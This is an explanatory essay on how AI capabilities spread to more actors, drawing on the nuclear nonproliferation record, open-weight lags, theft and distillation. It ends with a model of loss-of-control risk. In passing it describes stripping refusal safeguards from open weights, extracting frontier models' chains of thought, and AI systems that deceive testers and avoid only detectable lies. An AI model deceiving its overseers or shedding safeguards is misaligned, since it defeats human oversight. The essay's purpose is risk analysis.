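# The Proliferation of AI Systems and Its Place in AI Risk Strategy

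## What proliferation means when said of AI

The proliferation of AI systems is growth in the number of actors who can build, hold or use advanced artificial intelligence. An actor may be a company, a government, a criminal group or one person with a computer. Writers on AI risk took the word from nuclear policy, and many of their plans for avoiding a catastrophe depend on how far AI proliferates. Three developers can agree to slow down more easily than thirty. A company can refuse to help a customer make a weapon, but its refusal doesn't affect a copy of the model running on someone else's machines.

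Developers train a modern AI model on an enormous body of text, images and code. Thousands of specialised chips process this data and adjust billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Only a few organisations can afford training at the largest scale. But the finished weights are a computer file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model or train it further to change its behaviour. The computing power used to train and run models is called "compute", and "the frontier" refers to the most capable current models and the companies that make them.

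### What there is to count

AI proliferation can mean growth in any of four numbers. The first is the number of frontier developers, the organisations able to train a model as good as the best in existence. The second is the number of holders of weights, who may have trained the model themselves, downloaded it or stolen it. The third, which is much larger, is the number of people with access through a free or paid service. They don't have the weights, and the provider can refuse their requests, keep records and close their accounts. The fourth is the number of copies in operation, which depends mostly on chips, so one holder may run a single copy or a hundred thousand.

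A release in November 2026 changed these numbers by very different amounts. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had launched its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October. Less than two weeks later it put the weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, which let others deploy the model independently, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot had until then decided who could use the model and on what terms, but now anyone could download and hold the weights, and Moonshot could not recall them.

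Fewer people could run them. In *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, on the Chinese technology site IT Home, 问舟 (2026) put the weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, which is far beyond a home computer with consumer graphics cards. The new holders who matter are therefore organisations with servers. Some of them will offer the model to customers, so the number of people with access may rise too. People who already used Moonshot's own service gain little in raw ability, but they will have a choice of providers, some of which may drop Moonshot's restrictions. The number of running copies probably went up, but nobody records by how much.

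The number of frontier developers did not change. People who download a model get the finished product but not the chips, staff and methods that produced it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was also not at the frontier. The same article reported that it ranked first among open-weight models on a leaderboard of AI agents but thirteenth overall.

Other events change these numbers in different ways. A free tier can add millions of users without adding any holders. A spy agency that steals a frontier model adds only one holder, but that holder may matter more than the millions of users. If two leading laboratories merge, the number of developers falls while everyone's access stays the same. A claim that proliferation is dangerous or harmless is therefore vague unless the writer specifies which number they mean.

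People also use the word in neighbouring subjects. Some mean an AI system copying itself onto new machines without permission. Others mean the spread of nuclear weapons, which AI could contribute to by helping states build them. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that language models may soon do the work of some of the skilled people a secret bomb programme needs.

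### The nuclear record

Nuclear specialists distinguish horizontal proliferation, the spread of weapons to countries that lack them, from vertical proliferation, which happens inside countries that already have them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Nonproliferation* defines vertical proliferation as the qualitative improvement of existing stockpiles. Richard Haass's *The Other Proliferation*, in Project Syndicate, applies the term to the efforts of China, Russia and the United States to upgrade their arsenals. In common use, the term covers enlarging arsenals as well as improving them.

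Horizontal and vertical growth need not go together. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, wrote in the magazine Asterisk in 2023 that governments had done far better at limiting how many states had nuclear weapons than at limiting what those states built. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that nine states together held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and expected the long decline in the total to reverse.

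The AI equivalent of horizontal spread is another company reaching the frontier or another group obtaining model weights. The equivalent of vertical growth is an existing developer training a stronger model or running more copies of the one it has. Writers on AI nearly always use "proliferation" in the horizontal sense, which can obscure that capabilities and the number of running copies may grow without limit even if there are only two developers.

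Few experts expected the number of nuclear states to stop at nine. Robichaud describes a series of failed forecasts. In 1949 American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, and the Soviets tested one within months. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, observed in 1960 that no country had yet resisted building the bomb once it was physically able to. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s, based on a secret study's forecast that costs would fall by a factor of two to five. After India's test in 1974 the CIA listed ten more candidates. Since then only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have acquired the bomb, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads in 1989.

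The early forecasters were right about countries' technical ability to build nuclear weapons but wrong about what governments would do with it. In Robichaud's account, most countries that could have built the bomb weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against it, and about two dozen still keep some latent ability as a hedge. Several things influenced these decisions. The United States and the Soviet Union offered protection to allies that gave up nuclear ambitions. Exporting countries listed sensitive equipment and attached conditions to its sale. States that cheated risked sanctions or an Israeli air strike, as happened in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

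The legal centre of the system is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. According to NTI's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, states without nuclear weapons promise not to seek them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), while the nuclear powers promise not to transfer weapons and to negotiate towards disarmament. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a picket fence, which marks a boundary more than it keeps anyone out. It grew stronger over three decades, mostly in response to shocks such as the Indian test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. He gives perhaps the greatest weight to the norm that has led most of the treaty's 191 members to see little value in nuclear weapons as military assets or political tools. That norm still has support. By December 2026, 101 countries had joined or were joining a newer treaty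 that prohibits the weapons altogether, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). But the older system is under strain. SIPRI notes that the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome.

This diplomacy had time to work because bomb material is slow to make and hard to hide. Allison and Herzog explain that a state can do the final assembly of a weapon in a small laboratory, where outsiders will struggle to see it, but enriching uranium or extracting plutonium takes large plants or gives off emissions that instruments can detect. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the material, which both constrains a would-be nuclear state and gives other countries warning.

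People who compare nuclear proliferation with AI also often switch standards without saying so. The nuclear figure of nine counts states that have built the bomb, while discussions of AI proliferation usually count everyone who could do something with the technology, whether or not they have. By that standard, the nuclear figure would include the two dozen latent states, and the record would look more like success in persuading states not to build the bomb than in containing the technology.

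### How far the comparison holds

Someone who steals an AI model's weights can make as many copies as storage allows while the owner keeps the original, whereas someone who steals a warhead gets only one and the owner loses it. *AI governance challenges part 3*, from the Centre for Future Generations, calls the spread of models irreversible because people can store a model offline on many devices, and tracing the copies may be practically impossible. South Africa had the authority to dismantle its own nuclear arsenal, but nobody has that authority over a published model.

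AI also differs from nuclear technology in that the cost of reproducing any given level of performance falls quickly once somebody has reached it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner imagines what would happen if a small nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, at lower and lower levels of enrichment. Tracking large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants would be enough at first. Eventually anyone with a big enough plot of land would fall under suspicion, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would grow more invasive and less effective each year.

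Toner draws from this a distinction that matters for almost every policy on the subject, between policies aimed at the frontier, meaning whatever is best at the moment, and policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid or make smallpox in a garage. The frontier keeps getting more expensive to reach, so the actors there stay few and their computing clusters stay conspicuous. A fixed capability is expensive only at first. A government that wants to know who is closest to superhuman AI therefore has few actors to watch, but one that wants to keep terrorists from getting a competent biology assistant must watch more of them every year.

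The distinction also helps with a dispute over whether AI has any counterpart to enriched uranium. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argue that it has none. The core techniques are common knowledge and rival states can match frontier capabilities within months, they say, so any attempt at nonproliferation would constantly erode. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), treat AI chips as the counterpart and want states to ensure that only legitimate users get them, much as export controls have limited the spread of fissile material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with states that do not join losing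 access to the most advanced chips. Robichaud also considers computing power the most likely choke point, because observers can locate large clusters, though he adds that they cannot easily tell what a cluster is doing.

Each side is right about a different group. Chips limit how many organisations can train a frontier model, which Toner says may take hundreds of thousands of them. They are much less effective at limiting who can use a given capability some years later, because export controls, as she puts it, cannot stop anyone from stacking eight processors in a basement. Uranium is different because even a second-rate bomb needs the same scarce material. The nuclear comparison is therefore fairly good for counting frontier developers, but gets worse for counting holders of weights and ordinary users.

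The comparison with nuclear proliferation is imperfect even for frontier AI. Robichaud points out that the IAEA can do its work because specialists agree on what safe operation of a civilian reactor looks like and on which activities lead towards a bomb. There was no such agreement about AI when he wrote. Separating military from peaceful uses also helps little, since many people who worry about AI worry just as much about a civilian system that escapes control. And most nuclear policy tools, such as security guarantees and threats of sanctions, work by influencing governments. They have no effect on a criminal who has downloaded a model. In nuclear policy, this difficulty arises only with terrorists, who hold no territory and whom, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, states cannot deter in the traditional way.

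### Three definitions

Even people who share these worries define proliferation differently, and their definitions lead to different arguments.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an influential early account of proliferation. It described three obstacles to regulating the most capable models: dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent harmful use of a deployed model, and the abilities may spread fast. It called the last obstacle the "Proliferation Problem". The problem arises because creating a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 but using one cost vastly less, so far more actors could afford to misuse such a model than to make one. The paper named three ways an ability can spread: a developer may release the model openly, a rival may reproduce its performance, or someone may steal it, possibly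 before it is deployed.

The table of past cases offered in support seems to mix different kinds of spread. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its language model LLaMa in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, so many more people could hold the model. DeepMind had a model better than OpenAI's GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced it, which added a capable developer but gave the public no access. A Stanford team spent under $600 to imitate ChatGPT by training LLaMa on the outputs of an OpenAI model, and the result was only an approximation. The cases establish that abilities spread, but they are weaker evidence about how fast, because the times in the table, from immediate to about two years, measure different things.

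The Centre for Future Generations reuses several of these cases but defines proliferation more narrowly, as the rapid spread of cutting-edge models through free access, leaks or theft, leading to intentional or unintentional misuse. This excludes slow spread and independent reproduction by a rival. The larger problem is that the definition counts spread as proliferation only when it leads to misuse. That makes "proliferation causes misuse" true by definition and leaves no room to ask whether a particular release did more good than harm.

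*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats proliferation as the condition in which powerful technology with both civilian and military uses is within reach of a wide range of actors, including terrorists and rogue states, regardless of how it got there. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that regards human extinction as a likely result of the present course of AI development. They do not include proliferation in their list of catastrophes, but class it, along with racing between developers, as a factor that makes those catastrophes more likely.

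They list four catastrophes. Loss of control means AI systems pursue goals people did not intend and take power from humanity. Misuse means malicious or careless people use AI to cause catastrophic harm, for example with a biological weapon. War means a conflict between great powers over AI. Lock-in means harmful values or conditions become permanent, as under a stable worldwide dictatorship.

Separating proliferation from its outcomes makes it possible to ask how it affects them, and Barnett and Scher describe two such effects in their definition. Wider access gives dangerous tools to people who would misuse them. It also raises the risk of losing control, because a model that is useless for making weapons may still be good at AI research. Its spread then increases the number of groups that can work at the frontier and would have to agree to any pause. Lock-in does not follow wider access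 as closely. When they rate several possible futures, they count "limited proliferation" as an advantage of the one in which the United States government keeps advanced AI largely to itself, and they rate that future low for misuse but high for lock-in.

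## How AI capabilities spread from a few developers to many

Anderljung and colleagues listed open release, reproduction by a rival and theft as the ways an ability can spread. A rival can reproduce an ability by waiting until it can afford the training, learning the leader's methods from papers or new employees, or training its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, a technique called distillation. A rival that waits for prices to fall gets a model as good as an older one, while one that steals a model can get the best in existence.

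### Cheaper training and running

A newcomer can match an existing AI capability without help from the leaders by waiting for training costs to fall. Training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two causes for falls like this. First, chips deliver more computation per dollar. For AI chips, this amount doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Second, researchers find algorithms that need less computation for the same result. In image recognition, the computation needed halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

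Their model combines progress in hardware and algorithms. A developer invests *i* dollars, which the hardware available that year turns into an amount of computation, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*). Algorithms turn that computation into performance, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Both functions improve with time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year, which helps the biggest spenders too.

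Pilz and colleagues illustrate this process with three actors: a large investor at the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with a given "Capability X". The large investor becomes able to do so first, then the company, and finally the individual. By the time the individual can, the large investor's models are far beyond Capability X.

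Some invented numbers illustrate the two effects. Suppose a model with a certain capability costs $100 million to train, and that this cost falls by two-thirds each year. It will cost $33 million after one year, $11 million after two, $3.7 million after three and about $1.2 million after four. A developer with $10 million can afford it after roughly two years, and one with $1 million after a little over four. After four years, a leader that still spends $100 million per model will have one that would have cost $8.1 billion at the start.

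In practice, leading developers have increased their budgets. When Pilz and colleagues wrote, large investors were doubling their spending on training about every two years, and some were increasing it faster. OpenAI, for example, spent about $4.6 million on its language model GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 by 2023. The frontier that Toner described keeps getting more expensive because leading developers put the savings from efficiency, along with much more money, into building more capable systems.

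Leading developers lose their advantage on some tasks because models eventually become as good as anyone needs. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and once the leaders are that close to perfect accuracy, further gains in efficiency only help others catch up. Some dangerous abilities may also first appear in smaller models. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3 in the same year, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help people develop biological weapons.

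A threefold yearly fall in cost is about right for the period studied. A drop from $1,000 to $5 in four years is a 3.8-fold fall per year. In 2022, two years after GPT-3's release, Mosaic claimed it could match the model for a tenth of the original cost, which is a fall of about 3.2-fold per year. Multiplying the trend in chips by the trend in image-recognition algorithms gives 3.6-fold per year.

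Newer figures suggest that efficiency is improving faster, but they are harder to interpret. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, scores 148 and took about an eleventh of the computation. At threefold a year, efficiency would have improved less than twofold in that time. However, Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and OpenAI was presumably not trying to reach a score of 150 with as little computation as possible. The comparison is better evidence of how little computation a developer may need to match a level someone else has already reached than of how fast efficiency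 is improving in general.

Running a model of a given quality has also become cheaper. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute compared prices on hacking tasks that both models in a pair could solve every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the following April, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. Prices for another pair, Claude Opus 4.6 and the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2, differed only 2.5-fold.

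The larger figure is so high largely because the comparison starts from an expensive flagship model. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar overall ability. V4 Pro was 53% cheaper on one benchmark, 41% more expensive on another and somewhere in between on the rest. List prices also depend on what a company chooses to charge, so they only roughly reflect the cost of computing.

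Newcomers who train their own models still need a lot of chips and people who can keep thousands of chips working together. The chips are very unevenly distributed. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which faces American export controls.

### Published weights

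When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can use the model without training one themselves. They need servers large enough to run it, or an account with a company that hosts open models. They get the model's full ability on the day of release, and more control than customers of a closed service have. As UK AISI notes, they can keep their data in-house and adapt the model to a particular task, and no provider can change it or take it away. Anyone who holds the weights can also often easily remove the model's safeguards by reversing the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

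People who download an open-weight model get only the trained model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes these models from open-source ones, whose developers also release the training data and code. Few well-known releases qualify as open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen and found that none disclosed as much about its training data as the standard definition of open source requires.

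The main limit on this route is that the leading companies keep their best models closed. In all of UK AISI's testing since 2023, the models most capable at hacking have had closed weights. How useful a downloaded model is therefore depends on how far the best open model trails the best closed one.

### How far open models trail

Most people who measure the lag between open and closed models take an open model's score and look back to the day a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses this method with a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On 3 December it was still the best open model, so the passage of 29 days alone had increased the lag to 93 days.

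The lag is shortest when a leading open model comes out, so launch-day figures understate the usual lag. They also vary considerably. Raschka found lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, which became the best American open model on 1 December 2026. The open-weight lag can differ from the Chinese lag, because some Chinese companies also keep models closed. People often treat the two as the same because the strongest open models are now mostly Chinese.

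Averaging the gap between open and closed models over time avoids the distortion of measuring it on the day a model launches. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three. Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months from data on how long a task AI models can complete. With a 4.4-month lead, the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open models can.

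Other estimates are about twice as large, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a good example because many people tested it. Besides the two government institutes, the programmer yaroslavvb placed it on a chart of 324 open models in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. Estimates of its lag range from two to eight months.

| Who estimated | Tests | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
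|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, according to CAISI | Benchmarks that DeepSeek selected | About 2 months |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months |
| UK AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields, some of them non-public | About 8 months |

CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. It assumes that each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each question *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability of a correct answer is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ converts any number into a probability. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the resulting scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are roughly fourteen times as high.

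V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored much closer together on public tests than on an unpublished one. On a well-known set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and did not publish, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and the questions may end up in the training data by accident, but neither is likely with an unpublished test.

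CAISI is part of NIST, a US government agency, and the government would like the gap to be large. In NIST's 2025 announcement of CAISI's evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models, the Secretary of Commerce declared that "American AI dominates". But CAISI fixed its list of tests for V4 Pro before it saw the results, and others have found the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. The longer figure is probably the better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work. CAISI has since reported a shorter lag for a newer model, GLM-5.2. In July 2026 it judged that model, released in June, to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older (CAISI, 2026).

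It is less clear whether the gap is closing. It was certainly larger in 2023, when Meta's Llama 2 averaged 39.9 on four tests, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models did not close that gap until July 2024, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. UK AISI measured a lag in hacking of six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. On yaroslavvb's chart, the lag shrinks from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months in mid-2026. But a single strong release can change the apparent trend, and other measures don't show the gap steadily closing. The 17-benchmark analysis found the smallest gap in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and Epoch AI's average lag has grown by a month.

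Observers disagreed most sharply over how far Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, trailed American models. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead, after it beat the best American models in tests of web-page coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the belief in a lag of six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. On Artificial Analysis's index, K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, which was released only 49 days earlier. Raschka, who used a different index and counted from the publication of the weights, calculated a lag of 95 days.

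K3 did much worse in tests of hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. K3 never gained the ability to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten tries. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for the tests, which ordinary customers cannot do, so the gap between what a criminal can get from K3 and from an American service may be smaller than the gap in these tests.

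A fair central estimate as of late 2026 is that open-weight models trail closed ones by four months in general ability, though six to eight months is more realistic for work that differs from the published tests. Epoch AI's October figure for hacking is in that higher range. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored about where the best closed models had been six or seven months before, though some of the scores behind that comparison rest on only a few tests. All these figures count from a closed model's public release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the lag behind the true frontier is longer. The lag is the time defenders have to prepare before an ability becomes available without safeguards.

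### How widely people use open models

Nobody can observe how people use a model they have downloaded, so the best usage data come from companies that run open models for others. According to SemiAnalysis, one of them, Fireworks, handles about 40 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. That is around 5,000 for every person on Earth. Sales figures also show demand. In June 2026, before K3 came out, Moonshot's annual recurring revenue reached about $300 million, up from roughly $200 million in April, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV relayed. The figure understates use of Moonshot's models because it leaves out everyone who runs them without paying Moonshot.

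In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek still trailed American developers in adoption but was contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models. Price is a large part of the appeal. According to the newsletter Interconnects, open models make a task very cheap once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Many customers still pay for the closed models. This roughly matches the access and performance effects. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain ground mostly in repetitive, automated work.

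Closed models still do better on harder work. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. Mantell and Stewart say that no model reliably met Epoch's standards, but the closed models did best on well-defined tasks like data analysis, and the open ones struggled even with those. A business may well choose a cheaper open model to sort a million customer messages, but it has more reason to pay for a frontier model if it wants a research assistant.

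### Published methods, moving staff and stolen weights

Pilz and colleagues initially assume in their model that every developer benefits from a better algorithm at the same time. This was roughly true while companies published their research. To get more performance from each dollar, a newcomer needed researchers who could follow the papers and enough compute to apply them.

The leading developers have since become secretive. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but released almost no such information about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that improvements in efficiency were by then spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. These employees can bring unpublished knowledge, including what their old employer tried without success. But few people have this knowledge, leading companies can afford to pay them well, and the knowledge is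 of little use without the chips to apply it. Secrecy weakens the access effect because newcomers work with older algorithms than the leaders do. Groups that publish everything partly offset this. Lambert's examples include the research institute Ai2, which releases the data and code behind its OLMo models.

Only theft gives a newcomer the leading developer's current model, possibly before its release. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. They would need either the skill to break into a well-defended company or help from an insider, and then enough servers to run the model. They could use it without the owner's permission or safeguards.

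File size is a minor obstacle to theft. Copying the 5.6 terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes about twelve hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, which gives security staff some chance of noticing. If open models are four to eight months behind, a stolen model loses its special value within that time, because anyone will be able to download something about as good. Theft matters most when a few months' lead is important, as it could be between rival states, or when the owner has decided that a model is too dangerous to release.

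### Distillation

A developer distils a model by sending it a large number of questions, collecting the answers and training its own model to give similar ones. The Stanford team that imitated ChatGPT for under $600 did this on a small scale. The developer needs a reasonably good model to start from, chips to train it, and enough accounts with the stronger model's owner to collect the answers. The answers serve as worked examples that would otherwise take much more money or experimentation to produce. They are especially useful when they include the stronger model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The owner can slow distillation by closing suspicious accounts, hiding the reasoning or refusing certain questions.

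On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models since late 2024. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) identifies the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. *NSA Names Six Chinese AI Labs Distilling US Frontier Models* (Santage, 2026) lists the targets as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok model families. The agencies said the companies used ordinary paid access, grey-market resellers and premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and found ways to extract the models' chains of thought.

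China rejected the accusation the next day. A commerce ministry spokesperson called it groundless and said that distillation was a common, neutral technique that American companies also used (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies on this pretext. It defended distillation more than it denied the specific conduct alleged, such as buying access through resellers.

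AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The documents describe increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train Chinese ones, a practice called distillation. This supports the claim that distillation is widespread, but it can't establish how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several.

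The timing of Kimi K3 supports the more modest view. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol only 7 days before K3, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 37 days before. Moonshot had little time to collect answers from either model, yet K3 ranked just behind them on Artificial Analysis's index. Older American models may have helped a great deal, but a company that only copied would stay further behind.

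The Decoder, a news site, suggested that distillation could explain K3's poor results in hacking. American companies' safeguards block many requests for help with hacking, so a model trained on their answers would see few good examples. This does not fit well with CAISI's measurements of GLM-5.2, which was only four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall, even though its developer, Z.ai, is also one of the accused companies. A simpler explanation is that the American lead in hacking had recently grown. In April 2026, three months before K3 appeared, UK AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured. By October, GLM-5.3 had almost caught up with one of the two models responsible for those jumps.

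The compute figures are compatible with either view. Moonshot may have needed only an eleventh of GPT-5's compute to train Kimi K2.5 because it had learned from American models, because its engineers used compute efficiently, or both. If distillation explains most of the followers' progress, American companies could widen the gap by guarding their models' answers more closely, but if it explains little, closing all of those accounts would barely slow the followers.

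## Why more developers raise the risk of losing control

Every company that catches up with the leaders is one more that could lose control of what it builds. This risk therefore depends most on the number of frontier developers. People who download an older model can do harm with it, but others have usually tested and used it already, whereas a frontier developer is the first to find out what its system does.

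More developers are likely to mean more risk, for three main reasons. Each additional developer is another chance for an accident. Each also decides for itself whether a system is safe, and a single wrong decision may be enough for a catastrophe. Finally, developers who fear that a rival will beat them may take less care.

### Repeated chances

Suppose that N developers each build a very capable system, that each has a probability p of losing control of it, and that one such failure is enough for a catastrophe. If the failures are independent, the probability that every developer avoids one is (1 − p)^N. The total risk is therefore

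1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 1%, the total risk is 1% with one developer, 9.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

Real developers would not all have the same p, so it matters who joins as well as how many do. Nine developers with a risk of 1% each have a combined risk of 8.6%. If a careless tenth joins with a risk of 10%, the total rises to 17.8%. The tenth developer adds more risk than the second through ninth did together.

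The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose there is a 50% chance that developers either all keep control of their systems or all lose it, and a 50% chance that their failures are independent. The total risk for ten developers is then the average of 1% and 9.6%, or about 5.3%. For a hundred developers it is 32%, compared with 63% if their failures were certain to be independent. If developers were certain to all keep control or all lose it, the risk would stay at 1% however many there were.

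Developers could fail together because they may have the same blind spots. They use similar training methods, hire each other's staff and sometimes distil each other's models. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, identifies the difficulty of the safety problem itself as one reason their failures could be correlated. If ordinary training reliably produced systems with the intended goals, even a careless developer would probably succeed, whereas a careful developer would probably fail if training reliably produced systems with the wrong goals that still passed every test.

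The repeated-chances argument is therefore strongest between these extremes, where safety is achievable but requires care. If the first developer to build such a system is almost certain to lose control of it, a tenth developer adds little risk. Shared failures can also be harder to contain. If only one of ten developers loses control, the other nine may have trustworthy AI systems that can help limit the damage, but no such systems would be available if all ten failed for the same reason.

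The risk p may also change as developers learn from each other. If each new developer ran half the risk of the one before, starting from 1%, the total would stay below 2% no matter how many joined. But this learning requires early failures that people survive, notice and disclose. Carlsmith expects some such "warning shots", since weaker systems are more likely to misbehave where people can catch them, but he doubts that these warnings will be enough. Developers may correct the behaviour without correcting its cause. For example, penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that developers can detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what their testers are looking for.

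The formula depends on the number of attempts, not the number of companies, so one developer that trains ten risky systems takes as many chances as ten developers that train one each. The number of developers matters if it increases the number of attempts or reduces what developers learn from one attempt to the next. Both seem likely, because rivals duplicate each other's work and may repeat mistakes they never heard about, whereas a single company can apply the lessons of its first system to its second.

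### The least cautious judge

The formula treats p as a fact about each developer, but much of the risk comes from how people decide whether to deploy a system after looking at its test results. Carlsmith thinks that once a few actors can build strategically capable AI, more and more will become able to unless someone works to prevent it, and that they will make this decision differently. Even if most are responsible, some plausibly won't be. Some may trust their tests too much or dismiss the possible harm. Others may care more about profit and power than about harm to society, or operate where no regulator or court can punish them.

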